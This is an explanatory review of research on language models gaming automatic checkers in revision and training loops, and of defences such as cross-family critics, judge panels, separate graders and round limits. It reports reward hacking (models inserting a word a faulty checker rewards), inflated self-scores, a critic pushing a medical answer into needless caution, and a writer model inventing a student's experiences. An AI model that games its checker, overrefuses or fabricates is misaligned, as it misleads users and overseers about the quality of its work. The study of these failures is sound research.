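# Independent judges, judge panels and limits on revision rounds as defences against gaming the checker

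## How a revision loop comes to satisfy its checker and fail its user

Developers of language models increasingly use a checker, which is a second model or some other automatic program, to judge what the first model writes. A checker may be a language model with a list of criteria, a grader that works through a rubric, or a reward model, which is a network that predicts how highly people would rate a text. Because checkers are cheap and fast, developers also use them to shape a system's output: the system rewrites an answer until the checker accepts it, or trains on the checker's scores. These scores stand in for target quality, which is harder to measure and means whether the answer is correct or valuable to the person who asked. Checker-gaming, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, is a rise in the checker's score without a matching rise in target quality. Engineers commonly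 propose four defences: a critic from a different model family, a panel of judges, a final grader separate from the critic, and a limit on the number of rounds.

### The loop

A generator writes a draft, and a critic compares it with written criteria and returns comments, often with a score. The generator then uses the comments to rewrite the draft, which completes one refinement round. The loop repeats until the score reaches a threshold or the rounds run out. The generator and the critic can be the same model given different instructions. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used a single model to edit and grade essays for a fixed five rounds.

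When the criteria are general principles of conduct, the list is called a constitution and the critic a constitutional evaluator. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They gave a model a prompt that people had written to provoke harmful output, asked it to criticise its own reply under a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and asked it to rewrite the reply. They did this four times per prompt and then trained a model on the rewrites. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version, which trains the model to do all of this in one pass. The model drafts a response, goes through the principles, decides whether to keep or revise the draft, and gives a final response. A hospital or a bank can supply new principles at the time of use. Bell and colleagues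 compared responses using a judge that worked from the same principles as the responses did, so a win means better conformity to the list.

An invented case shows how such a loop can go wrong. A healthy adult took 400 mg of ibuprofen two hours ago, still has a headache, and asks whether they can also take paracetamol. The critic has one principle, "be cautious with medical advice". It scores each version of the answer out of 10, and the loop stops when a score reaches 9.

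The draft is a decent answer, but it scores only 6. It explains that most adults can take the two together, that the usual dose of paracetamol is 500 mg to 1 g, with no more than 4 g in 24 hours, and that many cold remedies already contain some. In round one the critic comments that the draft leaves out liver disease. The generator adds a line about it, which improves the answer, and the score goes to 7. In round two the critic flags the doses because a reader could misapply them. The generator replaces them with "follow the instructions on the packet" and the score goes to 8. In round three the critic comments that the answer still calls the combination safe without knowing the person's medical history. The generator now writes that it cannot say whether the combination is suitable and that the person should consult a doctor or pharmacist. The loop stops with a score of 9, although the answer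 now tells the person with the headache nothing they didn't already know.

Each comment was defensible on its own, but the principle covers only half of what a good answer needs, and nobody wrote down the rest.

Answers like the last one do get past real judges. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from a corpus of answers that assistants wrote from retrieved passages and in which human annotators marked errors. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages did not allow an answer, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The annotators marked the reply as an error. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in any of three runs, but flagged it once it could see the passages.

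The same researchers, at the company Hosho, then had a model revise its output using a judge's comments, on a task where a program can count how many of the user's constraints the output meets. When the judge never saw the task, the share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%, and the loss grew with each round. When the model was told to revise without any comments, the share rose to 87%. Most deployed judges see the user's request, so hiding the task was a harsh condition, but a judge that saw the request without the constraints did nearly as much damage. These figures measure harm to the output and don't include a rise in the judge's score, so they are evidence that a poorly informed critic makes work worse, but not quite evidence of gaming the checker.

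Bai and colleagues measured something closer to the headache case, and found that harmlessness scores rose with every revision while helpfulness scores fell. Some of that fall is to be expected, since the prompts were attempts to get harmful help, and a reply that no longer explains how to break into a neighbour's wifi should score lower on helpfulness. The scores also came from models trained on human ratings, and Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable at the high end. They also found that the revised replies were rarely evasive, so revision need not end in "ask a doctor". But when the request was harmless to begin with, a fall in helpfulness has no safety benefit to offset it. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), a study of critique and revision in small models, describes critics that flagged harmless first answers for needless rewriting until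 a more explicit prompt stopped them.

### Revising, selecting and training

Revision within a conversation is one of three ways to optimise against a checker. Another is best-of-n selection, in which the system draws n candidate answers and returns the highest-scoring one. The third is training, usually by reinforcement learning, which uses the score to update the model's weights. Experiments on the four defences cover all three, and a result from one may not hold for another.

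In a conversation, the generator gets written comments and makes a handful of attempts, and the effect ends with the conversation. Selection does not change the generator and can return only what it would sometimes have written anyway, though drawing more samples makes rarer outputs available. Training can make a once rare behaviour common in every later conversation. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) compares training and selection with rewriting stored prompts that apply to all later inputs. Wahi treats revision within one conversation separately because a misleading explanation there may spoil only one answer.

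In Wahi's toy example, a system has five possible outputs, which it produces with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Checker A scores them 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00, which is nearly right for the three common outputs and far too high for the two rare ones. Checker B scores them 0.90, 0.50, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.10. Its one large error is on the most common output, which is worthless. The probability that best-of-n returns a given output is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than that output and G is the probability that it scores lower. With Wahi's values, the averages are as follows.

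| Candidates drawn | Checker A: score | True value under A | Checker B: score | True value under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Under checker A, selection helps substantially up to about eight candidates, then wipes out that gain. Under checker B, even the first extra candidate does harm. Wahi also ran a stand-in for limited prompt rewriting through the same system. It ended at a true value of 0.60 under checker A, far better than heavy selection, and 0.04 under checker B. No language model was involved, so the numbers don't indicate how often each pattern occurs. They do show that the damage depends on where the checker's error lies and which outputs the method can reach. The headache loop resembles checker B, because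 any model readily produces "please see a doctor".

The fifth output turns up once in 200 draws, so somebody auditing checker A on ordinary outputs would hardly notice the error, but selection from 4,096 candidates returns that output almost every time. A small checker error matters so much under optimisation because search favours the highest-scoring outputs, which include those the checker overrates. An error that adds the same bonus to every output is harmless, since the ranking stays the same. Wahi (2026) writes in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on automatic prompt-rewriting, that the loop "does not average evaluator error away, it ascends it". In one case, the optimiser filled the system's explanations with the judge's favoured vocabulary. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system found defects no more precisely than before. The test suites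 were small, from 9 to 100 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs, but a jump of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

### Random and systematic error

Whether a checker's errors average out depends on whether they are random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random when its probability depends only on whether the output is actually good or bad, and systematic when it depends on something else about the question or the output, such as a keyword or the format.

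If a checker errs at random, it accepts a bad output with probability a, its false acceptance rate, and a good output with probability 1 − r, where r is its false rejection rate. The difference, 1 − a − r, is the checker's discrimination. If both rates are 20%, discrimination is 0.6, which is weaker than a perfect checker's but still favours good outputs over many examples. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a model that improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test although the experimenters had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. But another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

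Averaging also needs many verdicts, which a revision loop does not have. Suppose the loop stops at the first acceptance, the answer stays bad, and the checker wrongly accepts it with an independent 20% chance each round. The chance that the checker accepts it within three rounds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

Systematic error is worse, because a system can learn to trigger it. Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums with decimals, which have clear right answers, and deliberately built faults into the checker. In one run the checker accepted any output that contained the word "python". The model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number and, according to figures Gupta and Joshi give, ended at 0.6% correct, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept reasoning properly and put the word at the front, and its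 accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Another checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. When it accepted them on only one side of the right answer, it passed fewer wrong answers at the start, but training came out worse. The error rate measured beforehand is therefore a poor guide to how training will turn out. Systematic false rejections did much less harm. A checker that rejected every answer in English delayed learning until one model switched to Chinese.

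### Four defences and what each assumes

A critic from a different model family (another developer's line of models) is supposed to make different mistakes from the generator. If a generator and critic from the same family both mistake a confident tone for good reasoning, revision will make the output sound more confident. A critic from another family might catch this, but models from different developers may still share the same mistakes. A written constitution also does not fully replace a critic's earlier training. *Reflect* (2026) reports that an off-the-shelf self-feedback method sometimes based its comments on values the model had probably picked up in training, instead of the principles it had been given.

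Using a panel assumes that the judges' mistakes will cancel out. If three judges each accept 20% of bad outputs and their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts 10.4% of bad outputs and a unanimous vote accepts 0.8%. If all three err on the same outputs, both figures stay at 20% and the extra judges don't help. Real panels fall somewhere between, and Gupta and Joshi cite a count in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. Optimisation makes this worse because it favours outputs that the whole panel overrates. Wahi points out in the comparison of optimisation methods that repeated optimisation against the same panel can expose its members' shared blind spots.

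A final grader kept separate from the revision loop, so that nothing optimises against it, can still fail in two ways. First, an output that fools the critic may also fool the grader if they share a weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe models that were trained against one set of judges and produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge the experimenters had kept for evaluation. Second, if a rejection by the grader sends the answer back for another try, the grader becomes a second critic. The system in Wahi's field report allows three such tries, and Wahi concedes that they can shift the work towards satisfying the grader and away from the task.

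A round limit relies on the gains coming before the damage, which is true of checker A in the table but not of checker B. Bai and colleagues give some support for this order, since they judged that the first revision removed most of the harmful content and that later ones brought less obvious benefit. The main attraction of a round limit is that it doesn't depend on having a good second judge, but somebody still has to choose the number of rounds. They can't use the checker's score to choose it, because under checker A the score is still rising at 100 candidates, long after the true value has peaked.

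The test for all four defences is therefore whether target quality improves on a measure that does not come from the judges. An answer key, executed tests or human ratings can serve as this external anchor. For the headache answer, pharmacists could rate the draft and the final version without knowing which was which. A higher score from the critic or agreement among five judges would not count. Anchors can also be faulty. In Wahi's field report, a software bug had reversed some of the human labels, and the optimiser deleted correct tax rules from a prompt to match them. Testing a defence also requires running the same loop without it, because the final answer might have beaten the draft even without the panel or second grader.

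## Essay editing: one model as writer and judge for five rounds

Pan and colleagues' essay-editing experiment was an early demonstration that a loop can game its checker within a single conversation. Their model both edited and judged college application essays, and they paid people to rate every version. The judge's scores diverged from the human ratings over the course of the editing.

### How the experiment worked

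Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays from a collection made in 2019, before students had chatbots to help them. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another. The writer and the judge used the same rubric, which covers conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth of ideas, vividness of detail, and style. The judge scored each item and the essay overall from 1 to 10, and the writer saw the scores and comments.

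The researchers also varied whether each role could see one or three previous rounds of the conversation. Each essay went through all four combinations, which made 92 runs and 460 rewritten essays per model.

For the human scores, Pan and colleagues hired 23 people with a background in the humanities, tested them on essays of known quality, and gave them the judge's rubric. Three people rated each essay. No rater saw two versions from the same run, so none could give a version extra credit for being a revision. The researchers also set up another copy of the model as an offline judge. Much like the human raters, it read one essay at a time without the conversation, and the writer never received its scores.

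### Where the judge and the readers parted

With GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the edited essays much higher than the humans did. By the last round, the judge's scores had levelled off near their peak, while the human scores had fallen. With GPT-4, the judge also overrated the middle versions, but the human scores were rising by the end. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, although two models from one developer are weak evidence for that.

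With GPT-3.5, grammar and punctuation was the only item on which the human scores kept rising along with the judge's. On the other items, the human scores stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few rounds. This is probably because grammar has fairly settled rules, so a judge that knows them can keep finding real mistakes. A judge can't keep finding clear faults in an essay's depth in the same way, but it still has to comment every round.

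Pan and colleagues print one GPT-3.5 run in full. In the essay, a student leads a choral speaking team, finds that hardly anyone has come to practice, and wins the team over by having lunch with them. It ends with a joke about reaching the top three. In this run, the writer and the judge could both see three earlier rounds, and the judge scored originality as a fifth item.

| Version | Change from the version before | Average of the judge's five item scores |
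|---|---|---|
| Original | | 5.8 |
| 1 | Rewording throughout | 7.6 |
| 2 | New wording in the opening, two general sentences on leadership after the joke | 8.6 |
| 3 | None | 8.0 |
| 4 | Joke deleted, more sentences on leadership | 8.6 |
| 5 | Another sentence on personal growth | 8.0 |

Version 3 is identical to version 2, but the judge's score for detail fell from 9 to 7, so some of the change in scores is noise. The judge's comment on version 3 also begins by repeating its comment on version 2 word for word. The revisions added statements about leadership and removed the essay's joke. The additions follow the judge's initial request for more reflection and a link to general principles of leadership.

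The GPT-4 run printed in the paper has a different problem, which is that the writer made up experiences for the student. The judge's feedback called for personal anecdotes in an essay about happiness. The writer had no student's experiences to draw on, so it made up a difficult semester "during my college years", even though the essay was for a college application. The judge raised its depth score from 7 to 9 and called for more examples, and the writer added a made-up best friend called Lisa. The rubric doesn't cover whether the events happened, and a human rater who saw only one version could not have known. The human ratings are therefore a good anchor for how well an essay reads, but they could fail to reflect the harm to a student who submits it, which is a caveat to GPT-4's better result.

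### The same model without the conversation

The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores, even though it was the same model as the judge in the loop and read the same essays. This counts against part of Pan and colleagues' explanation. They propose that the writer and judge share blind spots because they are the same model, and that revision pushes the essay towards a text that both misjudge. The offline judge should have misjudged such a text too. Only the judge in the loop had the conversation in its context, so the conversation probably caused most of the gap between its scores and the human scores.

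The judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones when the writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The length of the history can't explain this difference, because the mismatched pairs saw more of it than the pair that saw one round each. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. The evidence is suggestive at best, because each combination covered only 23 essays and a real gap can miss significance in such a small sample.

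Both results suggest that separating contexts helps even without a second model. A developer who wants a separate final grader could start with a new session of the same model. However, the offline judge only scored the essays, and Pan and colleagues did not test whether it would stay accurate if its scores were used to guide the revisions.

Later work confirms that knowing an answer's revision history can distort a judge's scores, but not always upwards. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. In one condition, they added a note saying that the answer was a revision and giving its earlier score. They drew that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it was unrelated to the answer's quality. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note. The average drop was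 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. In a follow-up test on one model and task, neither a warning to disregard the note nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect.

This makes the essay result harder to explain. If a judge's scores move towards earlier scores, the low scores for the original essays should have held the later ones down. Something else in the conversation must have pushed them up. It may have been the judge's own advice, which the writer had just followed, but neither experiment tests the effect of that advice separately.

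In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested fresh sessions on the different task of finding errors. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of complaints that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the same session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the fresh one. Song excluded one run because its records could not be verified, and including it would have made the difference significant. The work has also not been peer reviewed, so it gives only weak support for using fresh sessions.

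### Defences that the essay experiment did not test

The writer and judge were always the same model, so the experiment can't show whether a critic from another family would have done better. In the error-finding task, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found no significant difference between a strong reviewer from another developer and a fresh session of the same model. Pan and colleagues did not try a panel either, and the offline judge never decided whether to accept an essay.

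Every run lasted five rounds, so the study did not compare round limits. With GPT-3.5, a limit of one round would have kept most of the improvement that human readers saw on some rubric items and avoided the later decline. But only the human ratings showed where the improvement stopped, so this limit is chosen in hindsight. A one-round limit would also have lost later improvements in grammar and the late rise in human scores with GPT-4. A proper test would set the limit in advance and apply it to new essays.

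### Inflated scores without a long history

Two other studies from 2024 found related problems in revision loops. In one, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues), a model revised tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. That study used simulated readers. The toxicity was a side effect that the loop was not trying to improve, whereas the essays got worse on the same rubric the judge was using.

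Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment closer to the essay one in *Pride and Prejudice*. They asked six models to revise their own work for up to ten rounds on translation, mathematics and writing a text that includes a list of concepts. They defined self-bias as the model's score for its own output minus the true score, averaged over examples. For most translations they estimated the true score with an automatic measure that compares the output with a reference translation. They also had one graduate student rate 50 translations from Yoruba before revision and after ten rounds. Scores ran from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect.

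On the student's ratings, GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. The translations did not measurably improve, although they became more fluent by an automatic measure. One translation should have described four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 instead wrote about "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this −11. After two revisions, the sentence still described non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes. The human rater again gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

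The model received only the latest version or comment at each step, so a long shared conversation can't be the cause. Xu and colleagues accepted a revision only if the model's own score for it went up. This rule favours revisions that the model overrates, much as best-of-n selection does. The team found the same pattern without revision, when a model picked the best of several translations by its own score. With LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, self-bias rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

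A fresh session may therefore remove inflation caused by the conversation, but it will not help a judge that lacks the knowledge to spot the error, especially once its scores decide which version is kept. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 accurate feedback from a system that could see the reference translation, the human score for the mouse sentence rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. A deployed system would not normally have a reference translation, but the example suggests that the writer could fix the mistake once the feedback had located it.

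### Evidence from newer models

Later studies test parts of the essay result, but none described here combines a shared history with human ratings of every round. The closest is Alexander's (2026) *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*. Seven models wrote small research projects, and each model graded projects by all seven. Each project went through two revisions, and graders used a 26-item rubric and a report on whether the code ran. Alexander then had all seven models grade the first and final versions, so most projects had scores from six models other than the writer.

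The average score from the grader in the loop rose from 59% to 76%, with most of the gain in the first revision. The outside graders gave the final versions 73% on average, compared with 65% when the writer had the same extra time and tool calls but no feedback. For Claude Opus 5.5, they gave 94% with feedback and 93% without, so the feedback added almost nothing.

On average, models scored their own final projects about 9 percentage points higher than the outside graders did, but the gap varied widely between models.

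| Writer | Average score from outside graders | Own score minus outside average, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | −7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93% | −3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86% | −1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86% | +8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | +23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | +37 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 36% | +4 |

The three OpenAI and Anthropic models at the top did not overrate their own essays. Some of the inflation among the lower-ranked models is general leniency, since models that gave themselves high scores tended to give other models high scores too. Scores were also inflated before any revision. Haiku 4.5 gave its own first drafts an average of 54%, while Opus 5.5 gave the same drafts 2%.

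These results are encouraging for the strongest models, but Alexander's writer started each revision in a new session and the grader worked from the current files. They therefore lacked the shared conversation that caused the problem in the essay experiment. The outside graders were also language models, with weaknesses of their own. When Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well, only one of them, simulated data, lowered the scores substantially.

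Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that eight models favoured their own answers in medical conversations, but that the bias did not change consistently as the number of visible turns grew from two to eight. Those turns were part of the conversation being judged, so they are not the same as a judge's own past comments. *LLM Review* (2026) tested several rounds of feedback on creative writing. A model judge's average scores for work by a small Llama model were within 0.02 points of human ratings on a five-point scale.

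In the market research report loop described in *MaRGen* (2025), the reviewer's scores for clarity and layout reached a perfect 10 within four rounds. Its researchers suspected that the reviewer might have scored later versions higher simply because they were revisions. However, a model that compared the versions without being told their order still preferred the later ones, as did the researchers after a brief inspection. Revision can evidently produce real improvements, even in a loop that could also inflate the judge's scores. Training on a model's own verdicts is riskier. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that it raised the judge's pass rate in three of five runs with a Gemma model, while accuracy on mathematics problems barely changed.

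## Nine judges from seven families: counting the independent votes

A single judge can mislead a whole revision loop, and the obvious remedy is to have several judges vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem, which supports this approach. Suppose a group is choosing between two answers, each member is right more than half the time, and the members' errors are independent. A majority vote then becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching 100%.

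If independent judges are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, three of them reach a correct majority 78.4% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). Nine judges reach a correct majority 90.1% of the time. But three judges who are each right only 40% of the time reach a correct majority 35.2% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy on questions that mislead most of the judges.

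In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for using panels of language models as judges. They tried a panel of three smaller models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) in place of GPT-4, then the usual judge. The researchers work at Cohere, which develops Command R. On three sets of factual questions, the judges saw a correct reference answer and decided whether another model's answer contained it. The table gives each judge's agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

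| Question set | GPT-4 | Best panel member alone | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less to run. However, Haiku alone did too, so most of the panel's advantage in accuracy came from its members rather than from pooling their verdicts. GPT-4 was also unusually weak at this task. An instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725.

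Pooling helped more in ranking chatbots. The panel's ranking correlated at 0.917 with the human one, compared with 0.883 for the best members and 0.817 for GPT-4. Pooling also diluted each judge's tendency to favour its own answers. On the factual questions, however, the judges were given the correct answer, which a critic in a revision loop usually lacks.

### From correlation to a number of votes

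The count of two votes that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested judges without such help. The judges were nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In an invented example, the first sentence is "a man is playing a guitar on a stage" and the second is "a man is giving a concert". Some people would say that the second follows, and others that he might be rehearsing. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events.

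Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used the majority label as the correct answer. The sample had 1,000 items per dataset, split equally among items with low, medium and high disagreement between annotators.

Kohli gave each judge a 1 on every item where it differed from the majority label and a 0 on the rest, then computed the correlation for each of the 36 pairs of judges. A correlation of 0 means one judge's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 means both err on exactly the same items. The average correlation on MNLI was 0.391.

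To turn this into a number of votes, take k judges whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is kσ² from the individual judges plus k(k − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Averaging divides the sum by k, and therefore its variance by k²:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

For n fully independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

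n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians use the same formula, from Leslie Kish's work, for samples in which people resemble each other, such as members of one household. For the nine judges it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so no number of judges with this correlation could supply more than about 2.6 votes. Panels of five, drawn from the nine, averaged 1.96 votes, so the last four judges added only 0.22.

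The figure hardly changed when Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels or made the judges' output more random. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, the figure fell to 1.94 and the panel became less accurate.

The effective number of votes measures the judges' independence, not their quality, so nine judges who guessed at random would count as nine votes. The formula describes how much averaging reduces the judges' errors, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, which Kohli calculated separately.

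### How accurate the panel was

For comparison, Kohli simulated a panel with the same nine judges but independent errors. The simulation drew each judge's vote at random based on that judge's own record of which labels it confused with which, kept separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. The table adds a fourth dataset, RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two responses to a prompt.

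| Dataset | Panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On the three language-inference datasets, the real panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the simulated one. The panel scored 0.2 points higher than the best judge on MNLI, a negligible lead, and the best judge scored higher on the other datasets. Shared difficulty explains some of the shortfall, since any judge is more likely to err on a hard item. But when Kohli sorted the items into ten levels of difficulty instead of three, at least 66% of the shortfall remained in every dataset.

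Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was correct 90.9% of the time, an error rate of 9.1%. Kohli estimates that the rate would be about 0.02% if judges of this quality were independent. Unanimous verdicts were still much more accurate than split ones, which were correct 63.1% of the time. A developer could reasonably use disagreement to flag items for human review, but agreement isn't proof that a label is correct, especially when a system searches for answers that the whole panel will accept.

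Kohli then tried to recover the lost accuracy with more sophisticated ways of combining the votes. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Another method used the correct labels to weight the judges by their accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real and the simulated panel, and on MNLI Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain majority. A third method, which gives less weight to judges that err together, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

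Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote. That may be true, but weighting can still improve accuracy. On SNLI, giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap, though this requires knowing which judge is best. The methods that counted every judge's vote did little. Weighting by accuracy failed partly because the judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, which made their weights nearly equal.

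### The panel as insurance

Kohli used the same labels to identify the best judge and to score the panel. A developer without such labels can't tell which judge is best, so the fairer comparison for them is between the panel and a judge picked at random. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat a random choice by 4.5 points on average.

A larger study with newer models, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), gives a better idea of how much this protection helps. It tested 32 models from ten developers, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, on 1,000 items from each of the same three language-inference datasets.

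| Dataset | Worst judge | Average judge | Best judge | Panel of 32 | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 59.7% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 68.6% | 1.97 |
| SNLI | 71.2% | 81.2% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 2.23 |
| AlphaNLI | 84.4% | 90.6% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 2.00 |

By Kohli's formula, these 32 judges supplied no more independent votes than the earlier nine. Even so, the panel beat the average judge by 2.4 to 5.3 points, and on SNLI it also beat the best judge. A developer would have had trouble picking the best judge from results on other datasets, because Grok 4.6 was the worst of the 32 on MNLI and the best on AlphaNLI. Luck probably raised the best judge's score slightly too, since it was the highest of 32 scores and an accuracy of 72% on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

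A developer with several hundred labelled examples of the task can therefore test the candidate judges, and the best one may do as well as a panel. Without labelled examples, a panel protects against happening to choose a poor judge. The panel may need only a few members, since the first five provide most of the independence.

Li and colleagues also show that the number of independent votes depends on what the panel is for. A developer who wants to reproduce the spread of human opinion would use the share of judges that choose each label, not just the majority. On this measure, the 32 judges came as close to the full set of 100 annotators as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. For a checker that accepts or rejects an answer, the count based on right and wrong verdicts is more relevant, and it stays near two.

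### When the reference labels are wrong

All these figures treat the annotators' majority label as correct, although the annotators disagreed on many items. In Kohli's MNLI sample, at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates cautious medical answers by two points, the scores are the same as they would be if those answers really were two points better. A researcher therefore needs an external reference to tell the two cases apart.

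But the anchor can make judges appear to share errors when they don't. If an answer's true quality is q, two judges' scores can be written as q + e₁ and q + e₂. The researcher doesn't know q and has to use a reference, q + η, where η is noise, so the judges' measured errors are e₁ − η and e₂ − η. Both contain the same −η, so when the reference underrates an answer, every judge appears to overrate it. If the noise has variance τ² and is unrelated to the judges' errors, it adds τ² to the variance of each judge's measured error and to the covariance of every pair. Afrin and Shihab point out that an error common to all judges would produce exactly this pattern.

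The effect can be large. Suppose nine judges have fully independent errors with a variance of 1, and the reference has noise with a variance of 0.64. Their measured errors will have a correlation of 0.64/1.64, or 0.39, so the formula will count them as 2.2 independent votes instead of nine. Wrong labels have the same effect. Nine perfect judges would all be marked wrong on exactly the items where the answer key is wrong, so the formula would count them as one vote.

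*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compares the answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On 160 questions, every model was wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on six others. The paper attributes this agreement to flaws in the test.

Some of the shared error in Kohli's study probably reflects ambiguous items rather than clear mistakes by the judges. All nine judges missed the majority label on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these were in the third of items with the most human disagreement. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the majority label. On average, 35% of the annotators chose the same answer as the panel.

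Noise is unlikely to explain the whole result, though. On the 179 items where people largely agreed, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 independent votes. This figure is less certain than the others, because Kohli found that the estimate stabilizes only at 200 to 300 items. The count was even lower on RewardBench, which uses a fixed answer key rather than 100 people's opinions. Across the three inference datasets, changing the label on all 28 items with exactly tied human votes moved the count by at most 1.3%.

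Li and colleagues tested the effect of noise more directly by discarding human labels. They used a measure that compares the variety in the judges' errors with the variety among simulated annotators. With all 100 labels per item, the 32 judges had an effective size of 4.24 on MNLI. This fell to 3.70 with ten labels and 3.35 with five, although the judges' answers had not changed. A noisier reference therefore makes judges look more alike, but the figure changed little between the larger numbers of labels, so having only 100 annotators probably does not explain the low count.

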